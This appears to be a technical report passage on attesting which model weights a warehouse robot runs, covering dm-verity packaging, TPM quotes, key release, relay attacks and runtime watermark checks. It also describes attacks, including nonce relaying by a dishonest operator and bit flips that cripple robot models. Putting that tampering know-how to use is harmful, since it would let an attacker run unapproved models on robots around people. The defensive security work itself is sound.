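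Tinfoil had the same gap on its servers. It runs each model in a protected virtual machine, a software-defined computer inside a physical server. The processor measures that machine as it starts, before the weights load. In February 2026, Tinfoil published Modelwrap, a tool that adds the weights' expected hash to the start-up record, along with the code that blocks data with any other hash. The report then shows which weights the machine can read, even though they load after the measurement.

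### From a published model to a checked read

Modelwrap prepares a model and ties it to the start-up record in five steps:

1. It downloads the model from Hugging Face at one exact version, checks the files against the site's checksums, and arranges the folders in a standard way.
2. It packs the files into a single disk image using EROFS, a Linux file system for data that never changes.
3. It cuts the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes and builds a hash tree over them, which ends in one 32-byte root hash.
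4. The root hash goes on the kernel command line, a list of settings that Linux receives when it starts. The processor measures that list along with the firmware and the kernel, so a different root hash produces a different report.
5. When the inference program loads the model, dm-verity, a function of the Linux kernel, intercepts every disk read. It hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. If anything differs, the read fails and the program never receives the block.

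Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes one more link in step 4. The command line carries the hash of a configuration file, which lists the root hash. The boot software checks the file against the hash on the command line before using it. The file can also contain the command that starts the inference program, including the folder to load the model from. Without this command in the file, a machine could have the right package on its disk but load a different model from elsewhere.

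The package includes the model's settings and tokenizer as well as its weights, so for a model like GR00T, the root hash would also cover the setting that discards 12 text layers.

Anyone can repeat the packing of a public model. According to Tinfoil's *Model weights*, the root hash depends only on the exact version on Hugging Face and a numbered "pack schema", which fixes the file layout and the packing tools. The usage example in Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026) is a language model with 3 billion weights, about the size of the warehouse robot's model. By default, packing runs in a container with fixed tool versions, and an auditor who runs it elsewhere may get different bytes because of the software on their machine.

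### What dm-verity takes for granted

dm-verity can't tell a right root hash from a wrong one. The Linux kernel's *dm-verity* documentation tells users to supply a hash they already trust, because there is no further check behind it. Someone who can change both the disk and the root hash can make dm-verity accept any model. The boot measurement closes this gap by letting an outsider see which root hash the machine started with.

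The measurements also have to cover dm-verity's options, because two of them weaken its checks. One makes dm-verity log a bad block and return it anyway. The other makes it check each data block only the first time Linux reads it from the disk, which helps machines short of memory or processing power but detects only changes made while the disk was out of use. A verifier that knows only that dm-verity was running can't tell whether either option was on.

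A package also contains a header that describes the hash tree, and someone who can alter the disk can alter the header. Modelwrap has ignored the header since version 0.2.1, published in July 2026. It instead takes the data length from the measured configuration and calculates the salt, a value mixed into every hash, from the model's name and version.

### The hash tree for a 6 GB model

A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so one 4,096-byte block holds 128 of them. For the warehouse robot's 6 GB of weights, the calculation is:

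```
6,000,000,000 bytes / 4,096       = about 1.46 million data blocks
1.46 million hashes x 32 bytes    = about 46.9 MB
```

These hashes fill blocks of their own, which dm-verity hashes in turn, until everything fits in one block:

| Layer | Contents | Number of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The weights | 1,464,844 |
| First hash layer | A hash of each data block | 11,445 |
| Second hash layer | A hash of each block in the first hash layer | 90 |
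| Top | A hash of each block in the second hash layer | 1 |

The root hash is the hash of the top block. The three hash layers together take up about 47 MB, or 0.8% of the size of the weights. Each layer is roughly 1/128 the size of the one below, so the total stays close to 1/127 of the size of the weights for a model of any size. Tinfoil measured about 0.8% on models from 549 MB to 554 GB.

To check one data block, Linux hashes that block and at most three hash blocks, 16 kilobytes in all, instead of all 6 GB. It usually hashes less, because neighbouring data blocks share a hash block that Linux has already checked and still has in memory.

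If someone changes a single weight, the hash of that data block no longer matches its entry in the first hash layer. If they correct that entry, the hash of the block containing it no longer matches the second layer, and so on up to the root. To avoid a mismatch, they would have to either change the root hash, which changes the boot measurement, or find different data with the same SHA-256 hash, which nobody is known to have done.

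### What the check costs

Packaging is a one-time job. Tinfoil's tool took 5 seconds to package the 549 MB model, about 4 minutes for a 183 GB model, and 13 minutes 25 seconds for the 554 GB model. Most of that time was spent writing the image and computing hashes.

The larger delay comes at start-up. On fast disks, loading a model took about 80% longer with verification when none of its files were already in memory. If the warehouse robot needed 10 seconds to load its weights without the check, it would need about 18 with it. dm-verity only checks data as it is read from disk, so once the weights are in GPU memory, it doesn't slow the robot's movements and can't detect changes to the weights.

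A newer version of Linux, 6.19, shortens the loading delay. *dm-verity* (Biggers, 2025), a proposed change to the kernel, describes hashing two data blocks at once on processors that support it. Biggers measured roughly 35% more throughput on both PC-type processors and arm64, the type in Nvidia's Jetson computers, though he warns that the measurements vary a lot. Tinfoil's timings come from servers. Hashing would take longer on a robot's slower processor, but with a slower disk, some of that extra time would overlap with waiting for data, so a maker would have to measure the delay on its own hardware.

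### Other ways to connect the weights with the record

Engineers have published at least three alternatives. They differ in what happens to a swapped file and in how much work an update takes:

| Method | What connects the weights with the evidence | If someone swaps the weights on disk | Updating the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelwrap | A root hash in the measured settings | The read fails | New package, new configuration, new reference value |
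| Weights inside the system image | One measurement of the whole image | The read fails | New system image and reference value |
| File measurement by Linux | The file's hash goes into a TPM register when a program opens it | The robot loads the new file, but leaves a record | New hash in the verifier's list |
| Encrypted weights | A key service checks the machine before sending the key | Encryption alone may not detect the change | New encrypted file and key |

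The simplest method to understand is putting the weights inside the system image. *Attestable AMIs* (AWS, 2025) describes how customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can build an image with one measurement that represents everything in it. A virtual TPM then reports whether a running machine has the same measurement. The mechanism again uses EROFS and dm-verity, with the hash on the kernel command line. Anything a program writes to the main file system stays in memory and disappears at the next restart.

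Tinfoil decided against this method because its models share most of their boot and serving software. It would rather maintain one system image and plug in different models. That reason matters less for a warehouse whose robots all run the same model.

Updates are harder on small machines. Many embedded devices keep two copies of their system. An update replaces the idle copy, and the device can fall back to the old one if the new one fails. *Mender, CM4, dm-verity*, a forum post about a small Raspberry Pi computer, points out that the two copies have different root hashes, and the boot software has to give Linux the right one each time. The poster wanted this to work with signed boot and all-or-nothing updates, but found no guide that solved the whole problem.

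A verifier also has to check the right register. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, register 12 records the command line passed to the boot program, and register 7 records the Secure Boot policy, which determines whose signatures the machine accepts. If a customer checks only register 7, signed updates still pass, but so do old images signed with the same certificate, unless the customer moves to a new one. If the warehouse's verifier checked only register 7, it could establish who was allowed to sign the robot's software but not which root hash, and therefore which model, the robot started with.

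### Recording files as programs open them

Linux can also measure files after start-up, using its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). An administrator chooses which files it covers. When a program opens one of them, the kernel hashes the file, adds the hash to a list and extends a TPM register, usually register 10, with the new entry. The verifier requests the list and a signed copy of the register. It recalculates the register's value from the list and compares it with the signed copy to check whether anyone has removed or altered an entry. It then looks in the list for the hash of the approved weights.

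Programs open files in varying order, so the register has no single correct value and the verifier needs the whole list. The verifier also needs to know what the administrator chose to measure. A common ready-made policy covers programs and the files that the administrator account reads, so weights loaded by an ordinary account may never appear in the list.

In its basic mode, IMA records a wrong model but does not block it, just as measured boot does with a wrong program. A robot that loads last year's weights will run with them, and the owner will find out only if someone checks IMA's measurement list. A stricter mode, IMA appraisal, blocks access to files that lack a valid hash or signature.

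Linux's *fs-verity* feature can avoid the time needed to hash 6 GB at every start. The kernel documentation describes it as a hash tree for a single file instead of a whole disk. Once a program turns on fs-verity for a file, the file becomes read-only, the kernel checks every read against the tree, and reads of altered data fail. IMA can then record a short value derived from the file's root hash without reading the entire file again. fs-verity works on three common Linux file systems.

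Changing models is easier with IMA than with Modelwrap because the maker doesn't have to alter the boot settings. But IMA's evidence is weaker. An entry in the list shows only that some program opened the approved file. Since the kernel does the measuring, an intruder who controls the kernel before the weights load can also stop it from recording anything further.

### Sending the key only to approved software

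A maker that wants to keep its weights secret can deliver them encrypted and release the key only to a machine that passes attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written by an AI security company with the developer of the Claude models, sets out how this would work:

1. A key service holds the key to the weights.
2. A TEE on the machine opens an encrypted connection to the service. Ordinary programs pass the messages along but can't read them.
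3. The TEE sends a signed attestation document that contains a temporary public key.
4. The service checks the document, encrypts the weights' key with the temporary key and sends it back. Only that TEE can decrypt it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places to run the key service. The model owner's cloud account is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over that account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights. The model owner can instead run the service on its own machine, but must then build it securely and check attestation documents correctly. If the service runs inside the TEE, the key never leaves protected memory, but this is difficult on some current systems because their TEEs have no permanent storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key wherever the service runs.

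The paper lists edge locations and customers' own premises among the uses, so the method could suit a maker that sells robots with a secret model. It serves the maker better than the warehouse's owner. The program in the TEE is a generic loader, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic want to work with many models. Its measurement identifies only the loader, so it would be the same for this year's weights and last year's. The service's log shows which key it sent, but the warehouse's owner can check this only if the maker shares the log.

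The loader's code handles the warehouse's camera images, so the warehouse would also want to see that code and know that the running program matches it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest publishing the code and making the build reproducible.

Trzupek writes that attestation "gates the key, not the model". A robot that fails attestation can't decrypt the approved weights, but withholding the key doesn't by itself stop the robot from running a different, unencrypted model.

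Encryption doesn't necessarily reveal tampering either. Modelwrap's disk encryption hides data but doesn't detect changes, so an encrypted package still has its hash tree inside. Modelwrap also derives each package's key from a master key and the package's root hash, so a key released for one package won't open another.

Key release complicates software updates. In Nvidia's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, a reference design for servers, changing the kernel, a driver or the inference program changes the measurements that the key depends on. Somebody has to record and approve the new measurements before the machines can get production keys again. If a robot maker used the same design and sent out a driver update without that approval, its whole fleet could restart without a usable model.

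### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE published a format for this kind of key release. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the format is for developers whose customers insist on running a valuable model on their own infrastructure. An OPAQUE executive told her that the format "protects the model from the customer", while existing protection shields the customer from the model.

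The Weight Custody Manifest identifies the weights and contains a policy that lists the approved measurements of the serving software and the hardware evidence required. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. The same executive, Imran Siddique, explains how a machine gets the key to the weights in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The key service sends a single-use challenge. The machine returns evidence that includes the challenge and a temporary public key, with evidence from the GPU if the policy requires it. If everything matches, the service uses the temporary public key to encrypt the key to the weights, then sends it back. A dishonest machine could pass on valid evidence from another machine, but it couldn't decrypt the key it received.

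Unlike a generic loader, this approach gives a warehouse one signed manifest that lists both the weights and the software allowed to open them. An auditor could compare the weights listed there with the ones in the test report. The manifest can also refer to an OpenSSF signature, which would link it to the maker's own signed list of files.

There is still little public evidence that it works. In Siddique's example, a request with the approved measurement received a key, and one with a changed measurement didn't. The example ran as ordinary software with made-up evidence and a placeholder key, without loading any weights. The 91 public tests check the protocol's logic with made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. OPAQUE told Pogorelec that it had run the real exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds.

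Siddique warns that an approved program that can export weights can still do so after the check. Pogorelec adds that the key service can't detect an attacker who has extracted a signing key from genuine hardware.

The requirement to renew authorisation at set intervals would be awkward for a robot, because a machine that misses a renewal must stop serving the model and erase the key. A server can return an error message when this happens, but a robot arm might be holding a crate above someone's head. In a large warehouse, it could miss a renewal just by losing its Wi-Fi connection. Trzupek raises the same problem with an MRI scanner, where shutting down the model can itself be a safety hazard. He proposes enforcing the check at start-up and when the key is released, never in the middle of a procedure, and defining a safe reduced mode for devices that fail it.

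### What a robot's computer lacks

Tinfoil built Modelwrap for data-centre servers, and much of its security comes from the server hardware. The processor encrypts the memory of the whole virtual machine and signs a report on how it started. Linux and dm-verity run inside this protected machine, isolated from the company that operates the server. Tinfoil also has the processor check during start-up that each GPU is running in its own protected mode. If any GPU fails the check, the machine doesn't start.

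Android phones have used dm-verity since 2013 to detect changes to their system files. On a robot, the difficulty is protecting the kernel that runs it. Linux usually runs directly on the robot's computer, along with the network software, the sensor drivers and the maker's update program. Someone who breaks into any of these programs and reaches the kernel can switch dm-verity off or point the inference program at other weights without changing the start-up record. On a Jetson Thor, the model would also run on a GPU that apparently has no protected mode.

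Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a way to use an accelerator without such a mode, by letting only the TEE communicate with it. They call this approach "not airtight" because the data travel to the accelerator unencrypted. The accelerator would also need encrypted memory, internal isolation and a way to disable its debugging functions. The approach requires a TEE that can run the rest of the model's software, but Trzupek notes that devices already in the field often have only a TPM, and some lack even that.

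Robots also store more than a server. Tinfoil's virtual machine keeps nothing when it restarts, except on optional encrypted disks for customers' data. Those disks aren't part of the measurement, and someone could replace one with an older copy without being detected. A robot has to keep its maps, calibration and possibly an adapter that holds what it has learned in the warehouse. All of these change during normal work, so they can't be stored in a read-only package.

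The package also cannot hold engines that a robot compiles for itself, because Modelwrap needs the finished files before the machine starts so that their root hash can go into the measured settings. If each robot in the warehouse builds its own TensorRT engines after delivery, Modelwrap could protect the weights that go into the compiler, but the boot record would not contain a root hash for the files the robot actually runs.

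## Requesting the robot's report and judging it

A boot record that identifies the right model is useful to the warehouse only if someone requests and checks it. We assume that the robots' maker compiles the engines once, packs them into a read-only image, and puts the image's root hash in the measured start-up settings. The verifier is a service on the warehouse's own server.

### One exchange from start to finish

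The service checks robot 12 before it leaves its dock:

1. The service sends a fresh nonce and lists the TPM registers it wants to see.
2. The TPM signs the nonce and the register values together. Engineers call the result a quote. The TPM signs with an attestation key, which Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ESAU*, describe as a stand-in for the endorsement key that the owner sets up with the help of an outside certificate authority.
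3. The robot returns the quote, its certificates and its boot log. The registers hold only final hashes, so the service needs the log to see which programs and settings produced them.
4. The service follows the certificates back to the TPM's manufacturer and checks that the attestation key is the one on file for robot 12.
5. It compares the nonce in the quote with the one it sent.
6. The TPM doesn't sign the log, so the service recalculates the registers from the log entries and compares the results with the signed values.
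7. It compares the log entries with its reference values and sends a verdict to the system that assigns jobs.

If step 4 checked only the manufacturer, it would let in a healthy robot that belongs to somebody else. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.

Here are reports from two of the warehouse's robots, with made-up, shortened hashes:

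| Check | Expected | Robot 12 | Robot 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Genuine TPM, key on file for this robot | Valid | Valid |
| Nonce | The one just sent to this robot | Matches | Matches |
| Boot log | Recalculates to the signed registers | Matches | Matches |
| Boot chain | 7a3e | 7a3e | 7a3e |
| UEFI Secure Boot | On | On | On |
| Root hash of the model package | d41b | d41b | 90c2 |
| Verdict | | Pass | Fail, model not approved |

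Robot 31's report is genuine. The service looks up 90c2 and finds last year's model, which the robot still runs because it was away for repair when the update went out. If an intruder had edited the log to show d41b, the register values recalculated from the log would no longer match the signed ones, and the report would fail at that check instead.

A verifier that stopped after checking the signature would have passed both robots. Prem, a company that runs AI models in protected hardware, warns its customers about this mistake. Prem's software also has a function that only fetches evidence, and the company notes in its documentation that a successful fetch does not mean the evidence has passed verification.

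### How old the measurements are

The nonce shows that the TPM signed the report after the service asked for it. The measurements inside may be much older. If robot 12 started at 6:00 and the service checks it at 14:00, the signature is new but the root hash dates from the morning. Birkholz and colleagues show how a verifier can limit the age it accepts by adding two intervals:

```
nonce sent until report judged       2 seconds
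weights measured until report signed 8 hours
greatest age of the measurement      8 hours 2 seconds
```

A warehouse that allows ten hours would accept this report. The robot supplies the second interval, so the calculation works only if the verifier trusts its clock.

A robot can put a signed timestamp in its report instead of a nonce, which saves a round trip over the network. But this requires a trustworthy clock, which many TEEs don't have. In a third method, a server broadcasts a new number, called an epoch ID, to the whole fleet at intervals. Each robot includes the latest number in its report, so the verifier doesn't have to keep track of a separate nonce for each robot. But an attacker who delays the broadcasts can make the verifier accept an old report as new. Birkholz and colleagues say that protecting the messages against reordering and loss doesn't prevent this delay.

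### Passports and background checks

Systems other than the warehouse's job system may also need the verdict. For example, a freight lift or fire door might admit only robots running an approved model. RFC 9334 describes two ways to get the verdict to these systems.

In the passport model, the robot sends its evidence to the verifier and receives a signed verdict, which it keeps and shows to the lift. In the background-check model, the robot gives its evidence to the lift, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the verdict.

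Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a service that uses both. Cohere, an AI company, runs language models for customers on servers with TEEs. A small program on the customer's side, the proxy, checks the server before sending it any data. What happens next depends on the server's processor:

- On AMD servers, Cohere uses a background check. The proxy sends a nonce, receives the raw evidence and compares it with an approved policy. The proxy is both the verifier and the relying party, a combination that RFC 9334 allows. For the GPU, it relies on a verdict from Nvidia's attestation service.
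- On Intel servers, Cohere uses a passport. The server sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, a checking service that Intel runs, and gets back a signed token. The proxy checks Intel's signature and the policy named in the token. Tokens last only a few minutes, so the server has to keep renewing them.

A passport would suit the freight lift, because the lift's small controller would have to check only one signature in one format. The passport also keeps working if the verifier is briefly out of reach. But the robot's state may change while its passport is still valid.

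A background check gives the lift a current answer but needs a working connection every time. It can also reveal more about the robot, because the evidence lists exact software versions. Birkholz and colleagues note that attackers can target a device more effectively if they know its firmware is weak, so a warehouse might prefer not to send that list to every door.

### Two formats for reports and reference values

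The operator of a warehouse with robots from three makers would like all of them to report in the same way. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines a common container for such reports. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it in April 2025 as RFC 9711, on its standards track.

An EAT is a signed list of named claims about a device. A small example in the IETF text has five claims: a nonce, a permanent serial number, a number identifying the manufacturer, the software's name and its version. The nonce must have at least 64 bits of randomness so that nobody can guess it. Tokens can contain other tokens, which helps when a robot has several computers. A verifier can also use an EAT to send its verdict.

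The EAT format makes no claim mandatory, and a receiver ignores claims it doesn't recognise unless a particular use requires otherwise. The small example names its software without giving a hash, so a robot could send a valid EAT that doesn't identify its model. Makers and buyers therefore need a profile, a written agreement on what the tokens for one purpose must contain. The warehouse should also ask which claims its verifier has checked, because a verifier may copy some claims from the robot's report into the verdict unchanged.

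CoRIM covers the other side of the comparison. Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, specify a signed file that tells a verifier what a correct device should report. It can hold:

- exact hashes, and values that indicate an undesired state
- ranges and minimum security version numbers
- endorsements, such as test results or certification data
- a list of the sources that are currently active

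Several companies can each describe the part they know best. For the warehouse robot, Nvidia could describe its boot software, and the maker could describe the model package and everything else it added. Endorsements can also be conditional, so a laboratory could issue one that applies only if the robot reports the hash of the model the laboratory tested. A verifier could then process the link between test and model automatically.

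CoRIM isn't a standard yet. Draft 12, dated 1 November 2026, is in last call, the final round of comments within its working group. The group intends it to become a Proposed Standard. Fioccola (2026), in *draft-ietf-rats-corim-09 early Opsdir review*, raised minor concerns about an earlier draft in January and wanted the group to resolve them before publication. A maker could build on the draft now, but details may change. Using CoRIM also still requires agreement on what a model's hash covers.

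### Replayed and relayed reports

A compromised robot can present another machine's good report or an old one of its own. *PRA-TLS* (2026) distinguishes replay, in which an attacker resends an earlier report, from relay, in which the attacker passes the verifier's request to a correct machine and returns that machine's answer.

A nonce prevents a robot from replaying an old report, but not from relaying the challenge to another robot. A dishonest operator could put a cheaper model on fifty robots and keep one robot running the correct model in the office. Whenever the service challenged one of the fifty, that robot would forward the nonce to the office robot and get back a new, properly signed report.

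Keeping a separate key on file for each robot defeats this version, because the office robot can't sign as robot 12. The operator could still leave robot 12's computer running the approved model and have a second computer drive the motors. Somebody would have to look inside the robot, or get evidence from the motor controllers as well as the computer, to notice that.

A relay also threatens the connection between robot and server, which usually uses TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. In *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) point out that TLS normally confirms the other side's network identity but does not verify its software. If the report is not tied to the connection, one machine can supply the report while another receives the data.

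The remedy is to put something from the connection into the signed report. Cohere's servers include a public encryption key in theirs, so a machine in the middle can't read what the customer's proxy sends. A machine does much the same when it requests the key to encrypted weights.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) uses a value that TLS already creates. At the start of each connection, the server sends a temporary public value, Y. The report contains a hash of it:

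```
b = hash(server's role, type of key exchange, Y)
```

The client calculates b from its own connection. If a report came from a different connection, its b won't match. The method assumes the secret behind Y stays inside the protected machine.

Binding a report to a connection securely is difficult. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks, to examine seven ways of doing so while TLS is still setting up the connection. All seven, including binding a nonce, the server's public key, or both, let an attacker get a client to accept evidence from a different machine.

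The analysis assumes that the attacker can obtain a temporary private key from the protected machine, which is difficult. Vendors still took the results seriously. One flaw received the public identifier CVE-2026-33697 and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The team behind one proposed standard withdrew its draft in July 2026, and the company Privasys moved to a different method in September.

Sardar and colleagues recommend finishing the connection setup before requesting the report. They argue that the report must be tied to a secret that only the two ends share, because an attacker can copy anything public. *TEE Anchor* (2026) is less strict. It considers binding only a nonce weak but binding the server's certificate robust. The IETF hasn't settled the matter, and its *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* listed competing drafts for both approaches in September 2026.

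Most of this research concerns servers with TEEs. On a robot that has only a TPM, the connection key may sit in ordinary Linux memory, where an intruder can copy it. Hsu and colleagues use a TPM function called sealing to tie the connection to the start-up record. The TPM stores a secret and releases it only if the registers hold the same values as when it was sealed. The robot needs that secret to calculate the connection key, so it can't open the connection if it started with different software. Sealing can't detect an intruder who arrives after start-up, and each update that changes the registers requires resealing the secret.

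### Robots with several computers

When a robot has several computers, RFC 9334 calls the one that forwards the others' evidence the lead attester. That computer also reports how the parts fit together.

The lead computer can also judge the others itself and send only its conclusions. This reduces the data sent over a slow network, but a fault in the lead computer puts all of the conclusions in doubt.

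The verifier needs to know which parts to expect, because a report that omits the arm's controller might otherwise look fine. Prem handles a similar problem on servers with several GPUs. Its software checks that the set of GPUs matches Nvidia's signed result, rejects duplicates, and fails the whole set if one GPU fails.

### Poor connections

*Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets via Hardware Attestation* (Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues, 2026) tested a check of this kind on a small wheeled robot with a Raspberry Pi and a TPM. Before a mission, the robot had to answer a challenge with its TPM, and robots without a registered TPM couldn't join the fleet. The check added 314 milliseconds to start-up, which is negligible for a robot that starts once per shift.

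The same experiments show how easily a robot can lose contact. The team flooded the Wi-Fi network with forged disconnection messages, which cut off every device at once. The robot stopped receiving commands and veered off its path.

If a warehouse stopped every robot that missed a check, anyone with a cheap Wi-Fi adapter could therefore halt the fleet, but if it ignored missed checks, a dishonest operator could avoid them by staying offline. A workable compromise is to let each passed check count for a limited time. Cohere's limit of a few minutes would be too short for a robot that works in a basement, but a whole shift might be reasonable. The robot can also store its start-up measurements and have the TPM sign them when the network returns.

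A missing report can also be evidence of tampering. Hsu and colleagues describe an earlier system, DARPA, in which neighbouring devices exchange regular messages and report any device that goes quiet. Its designers reasoned that a physical attack takes time, so a device that someone has opened up will miss some of these exchanges. A robot with a flat battery will miss them too, so someone has to inspect a silent robot to find the cause.

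### Fleets that are only partly updated

Updating 200 robots takes time, because some are charging, under repair or out of range. If the service accepts only the new model's hash from the first day, most of the fleet fails the check. The service can instead accept both the old and new hashes until a date the warehouse sets. Without that date, the old model stays approved indefinitely, and an intruder can reinstall it and still pass the check.

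The service can check boot software against a minimum version number instead of a list, which is less work because one rule covers every later release. A model's hash doesn't show whether the model is older or newer than the approved one, so the service needs an up-to-date list of approved hashes.

The opposite problem occurs when the robots are current and the list is out of date. If the maker sends out a new model on Monday and the reference values on Wednesday, every updated robot fails the check for two days. The maker can avoid this by publishing the values first. Staff who see false alarms every week will start to ignore the real ones. The Trusted Computing Group argues similarly that operators of AI data centres, where one wrong verdict can lead operators to reject hardware worth millions, can act firmly on failures only if nearly all of them reflect real problems.

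### What to do when a robot fails

In 2019, *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, a study of attacks on robot software, left open who should validate a robot's attestation and what should happen after a failure. The right response depends on which check failed:

| What the service sees | Likely explanations | Sensible first response |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | Flat battery, poor Wi-Fi, jamming, or an operator avoiding the check | Let the current pass expire, then assign no new jobs |
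| An error before any evidence arrives | Expired password, network fault | Fix the cause and try again |
| An old nonce | Software fault, or a replayed report | Ask again, and investigate if it recurs |
| A log that doesn't match the registers | Incomplete or altered log | Take the robot out of service and examine it |
| Last year's model | Missed update | Send the robot to its dock and update it |
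| An unknown model hash | Missing reference value, or a substituted model | Keep the robot idle until someone identifies the model |

The verdict should include the reason for a failure, because a plain "fail" would hide these differences. Prem's software distinguishes a rejected request, such as one with a wrong password, from a failed attestation, and it retries after brief network faults. Prem also recommends recording the policy version, the result of each check, and the reason for each decision. The record should leave out passwords and customers' data.

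Before a shift, the response is easy because the robot can stay in its dock. Gonzales and colleagues tested only responses before a shift. Stopping a robot in the middle of a lift can be dangerous, as with a missed key renewal, but letting it continue means trusting a model that nobody has identified.

RFC 9334 describes a watchdog, a protected timer that forces a device to restart unless the timer regularly receives fresh verdicts. This helps against malware that blocks updates, but it would be dangerous on a robot, where the restart could come while an arm is lifting something.

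A better-fitting example from the RFC is equipment that could cause harm and accepts commands only from a computer that has passed attestation. A motor controller could apply this rule in stages, refusing to start a new lift once the main computer's pass expires but still lowering the current load slowly. The program that lowers the load must not depend on the unidentified model, and it needs its own testing. None of these attestation sources reports a test of such a controller on a working robot, so a warehouse would have to work out the safe response with the maker before switching on automatic enforcement.

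### Who should run the verifier

Having the maker run the verifier would be easiest, because the maker knows its own software and has the reference values, but the warehouse would then have to trust the maker. If the maker installed a cheaper model, it could add that model's hash to the approved list, and the verifier would still show the warehouse a green tick for every robot.

Having an outside cloud service judge the report instead of the maker adds another company to trust. Hsu and colleagues criticise earlier research for assuming that the verifier is trustworthy. They worry about administrators who misuse their access through a device-management service. In their design, a cloud service helps check many devices at once but needs the owner's authorisation before it can access them.

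Cohere's documentation shows how a company can reduce its own role in judging the report while still relying on chip makers. The policies that the proxy applies on AMD servers carry a public signature and appear in a transparency log, but Nvidia still judges its own GPUs. On Intel servers, customers can ask for proof that Intel's verifier ran unmodified code, but that proof also comes from Intel's protected hardware. Intel has no obvious reason to lie about Cohere's software, so this is much better than Cohere checking itself, but it wouldn't help if Intel's hardware had a flaw or someone had stolen Intel's attestation keys.

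The warehouse's best choice is probably to run the verifier on its own server, since verification takes little computation and open-source software such as Keylime can do much of it. The warehouse would have to protect that server carefully. Birkholz and colleagues warn that anyone who can change the reference values or the rules can make a bad robot pass.

An independent verifier doesn't help much if all the reference values come from the maker. The warehouse should take the model's hash from the laboratory's test report and the values for Nvidia's boot software from an auditor.

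For the remaining software, Xie and colleagues propose that users audit the source code, rebuild it, and record the resulting hash as the expected value before checking the device against it. This needs no central auditor. To test whether AI coding agents could do the audit, they planted ten faults in their own system. One agent found eight and another found all ten. But the trusted part of that system is only 851 lines long, while a robot's operating system has millions. A warehouse could realistically audit only a small part this way, such as the program that loads the model.

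## Checking the model after it has loaded

Suppose robot 12 passes its start-up check at 6:00. By 14:00, a maintenance program could have loaded a different model, or an intruder could have overwritten some of the weights in memory, where dm-verity no longer checks them. The start-up record would not show either change.

### How little has to change

Weights in memory can change even if no program writes to them. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and repeated, rapid access to one row of cells can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows, changing the bits stored there. This effect is called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first such faults in the memory of a standalone Nvidia GPU, the A6000, which many workstations use.

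Five well-known image-recognition models with 16-bit weights labelled between 57% and 80% of images correctly when unaltered. After a single bit changed in one weight, none of them got more than 0.12% right. The damage depended on which bit changed. Changing the part of the number that sets its size was disastrous, while changing its less significant digits made almost no difference.

The attack worked only if the attacker could run programs on the same GPU as the victim and the GPU's error correction was off. Error correction stores extra check bits so that the memory can repair a single changed bit. Turning it on slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and used 6.5% of the memory. Lin and colleagues found no faults on two other Nvidia GPUs they tried. The result shows how much one changed bit can matter, but it doesn't show that a warehouse robot is vulnerable, because the robot normally runs only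 its maker's programs and its computer uses a different type of memory.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested how flipped bits affect robot models with 8-bit weights. In simulation, the unaltered OpenVLA completed 88% of one set of tasks. It failed all 50 attempts after three chosen bits were flipped, but still completed 80% after 300 random flips. Models like π0, which build up each movement over several steps, failed only after roughly 100 to 300 chosen flips.

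The team also tried 100 chosen changes on a real robot arm, and its successes fell from 14 in 20 attempts to none in 20. They made the changes in software, so the experiment shows the effect of the changes but not that an attacker could cause those particular changes in a robot's memory.

These results suggest that accidental faults are usually harmless but deliberate ones can be devastating. They also suggest where to concentrate protection. In one model, protecting 3.1% of the weights kept the success rate at 60% after 100 targeted changes to the rest.

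Staff would soon notice a robot that fails every task. An attacker who wants to avoid attention would make a subtler change, which is also harder to detect automatically.

### Checking a few layers at a time

The obvious remedy is to keep checking the weights while the model runs, but this is difficult on small Arm devices because the protected part of the processor typically has only 10 to 32 MB of memory and the model may take up several gigabytes. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model in ordinary memory and has a protected program inspect a few randomly chosen layers at a time.

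The device's maker first puts a watermark in every layer. It adjusts the layer's weights slightly so that certain secret inputs produce a chosen sequence of bits, on average 20 per layer. The adjustment minimises a sum of two terms:

```
|secret matrix x layer output - chosen bits|  +  a x (change in weights)^2
```

The first term moves the layer towards the right bits, and the second keeps its weights close to the originals. The maker embeds the watermark before quantization and again afterwards, because rounding the weights can damage it. The effect on quality was small, with perplexity rising by an average of 0.62% in 4-bit models and 0.07% in 8-bit ones.

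On the device, each check has five steps:

1. After every 100 tokens, a timer in the protected environment starts a check.
2. The protected program picks some layers at random, such as 4 out of 36.
3. The device copies those layers into protected memory.
4. The program runs the secret inputs through each layer and decodes the bits. It has the correct input for every layer in storage, so it can check layer 20 without running the 19 before it.
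5. If any bit is wrong, or the layers don't arrive in time, the device stops the model.

Someone could keep an approved copy of the model for the checks and run a different one. To prevent this, AttestLLM uses a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the operating system. The hypervisor tracks the memory the running model occupies and blocks the model if that memory changes.

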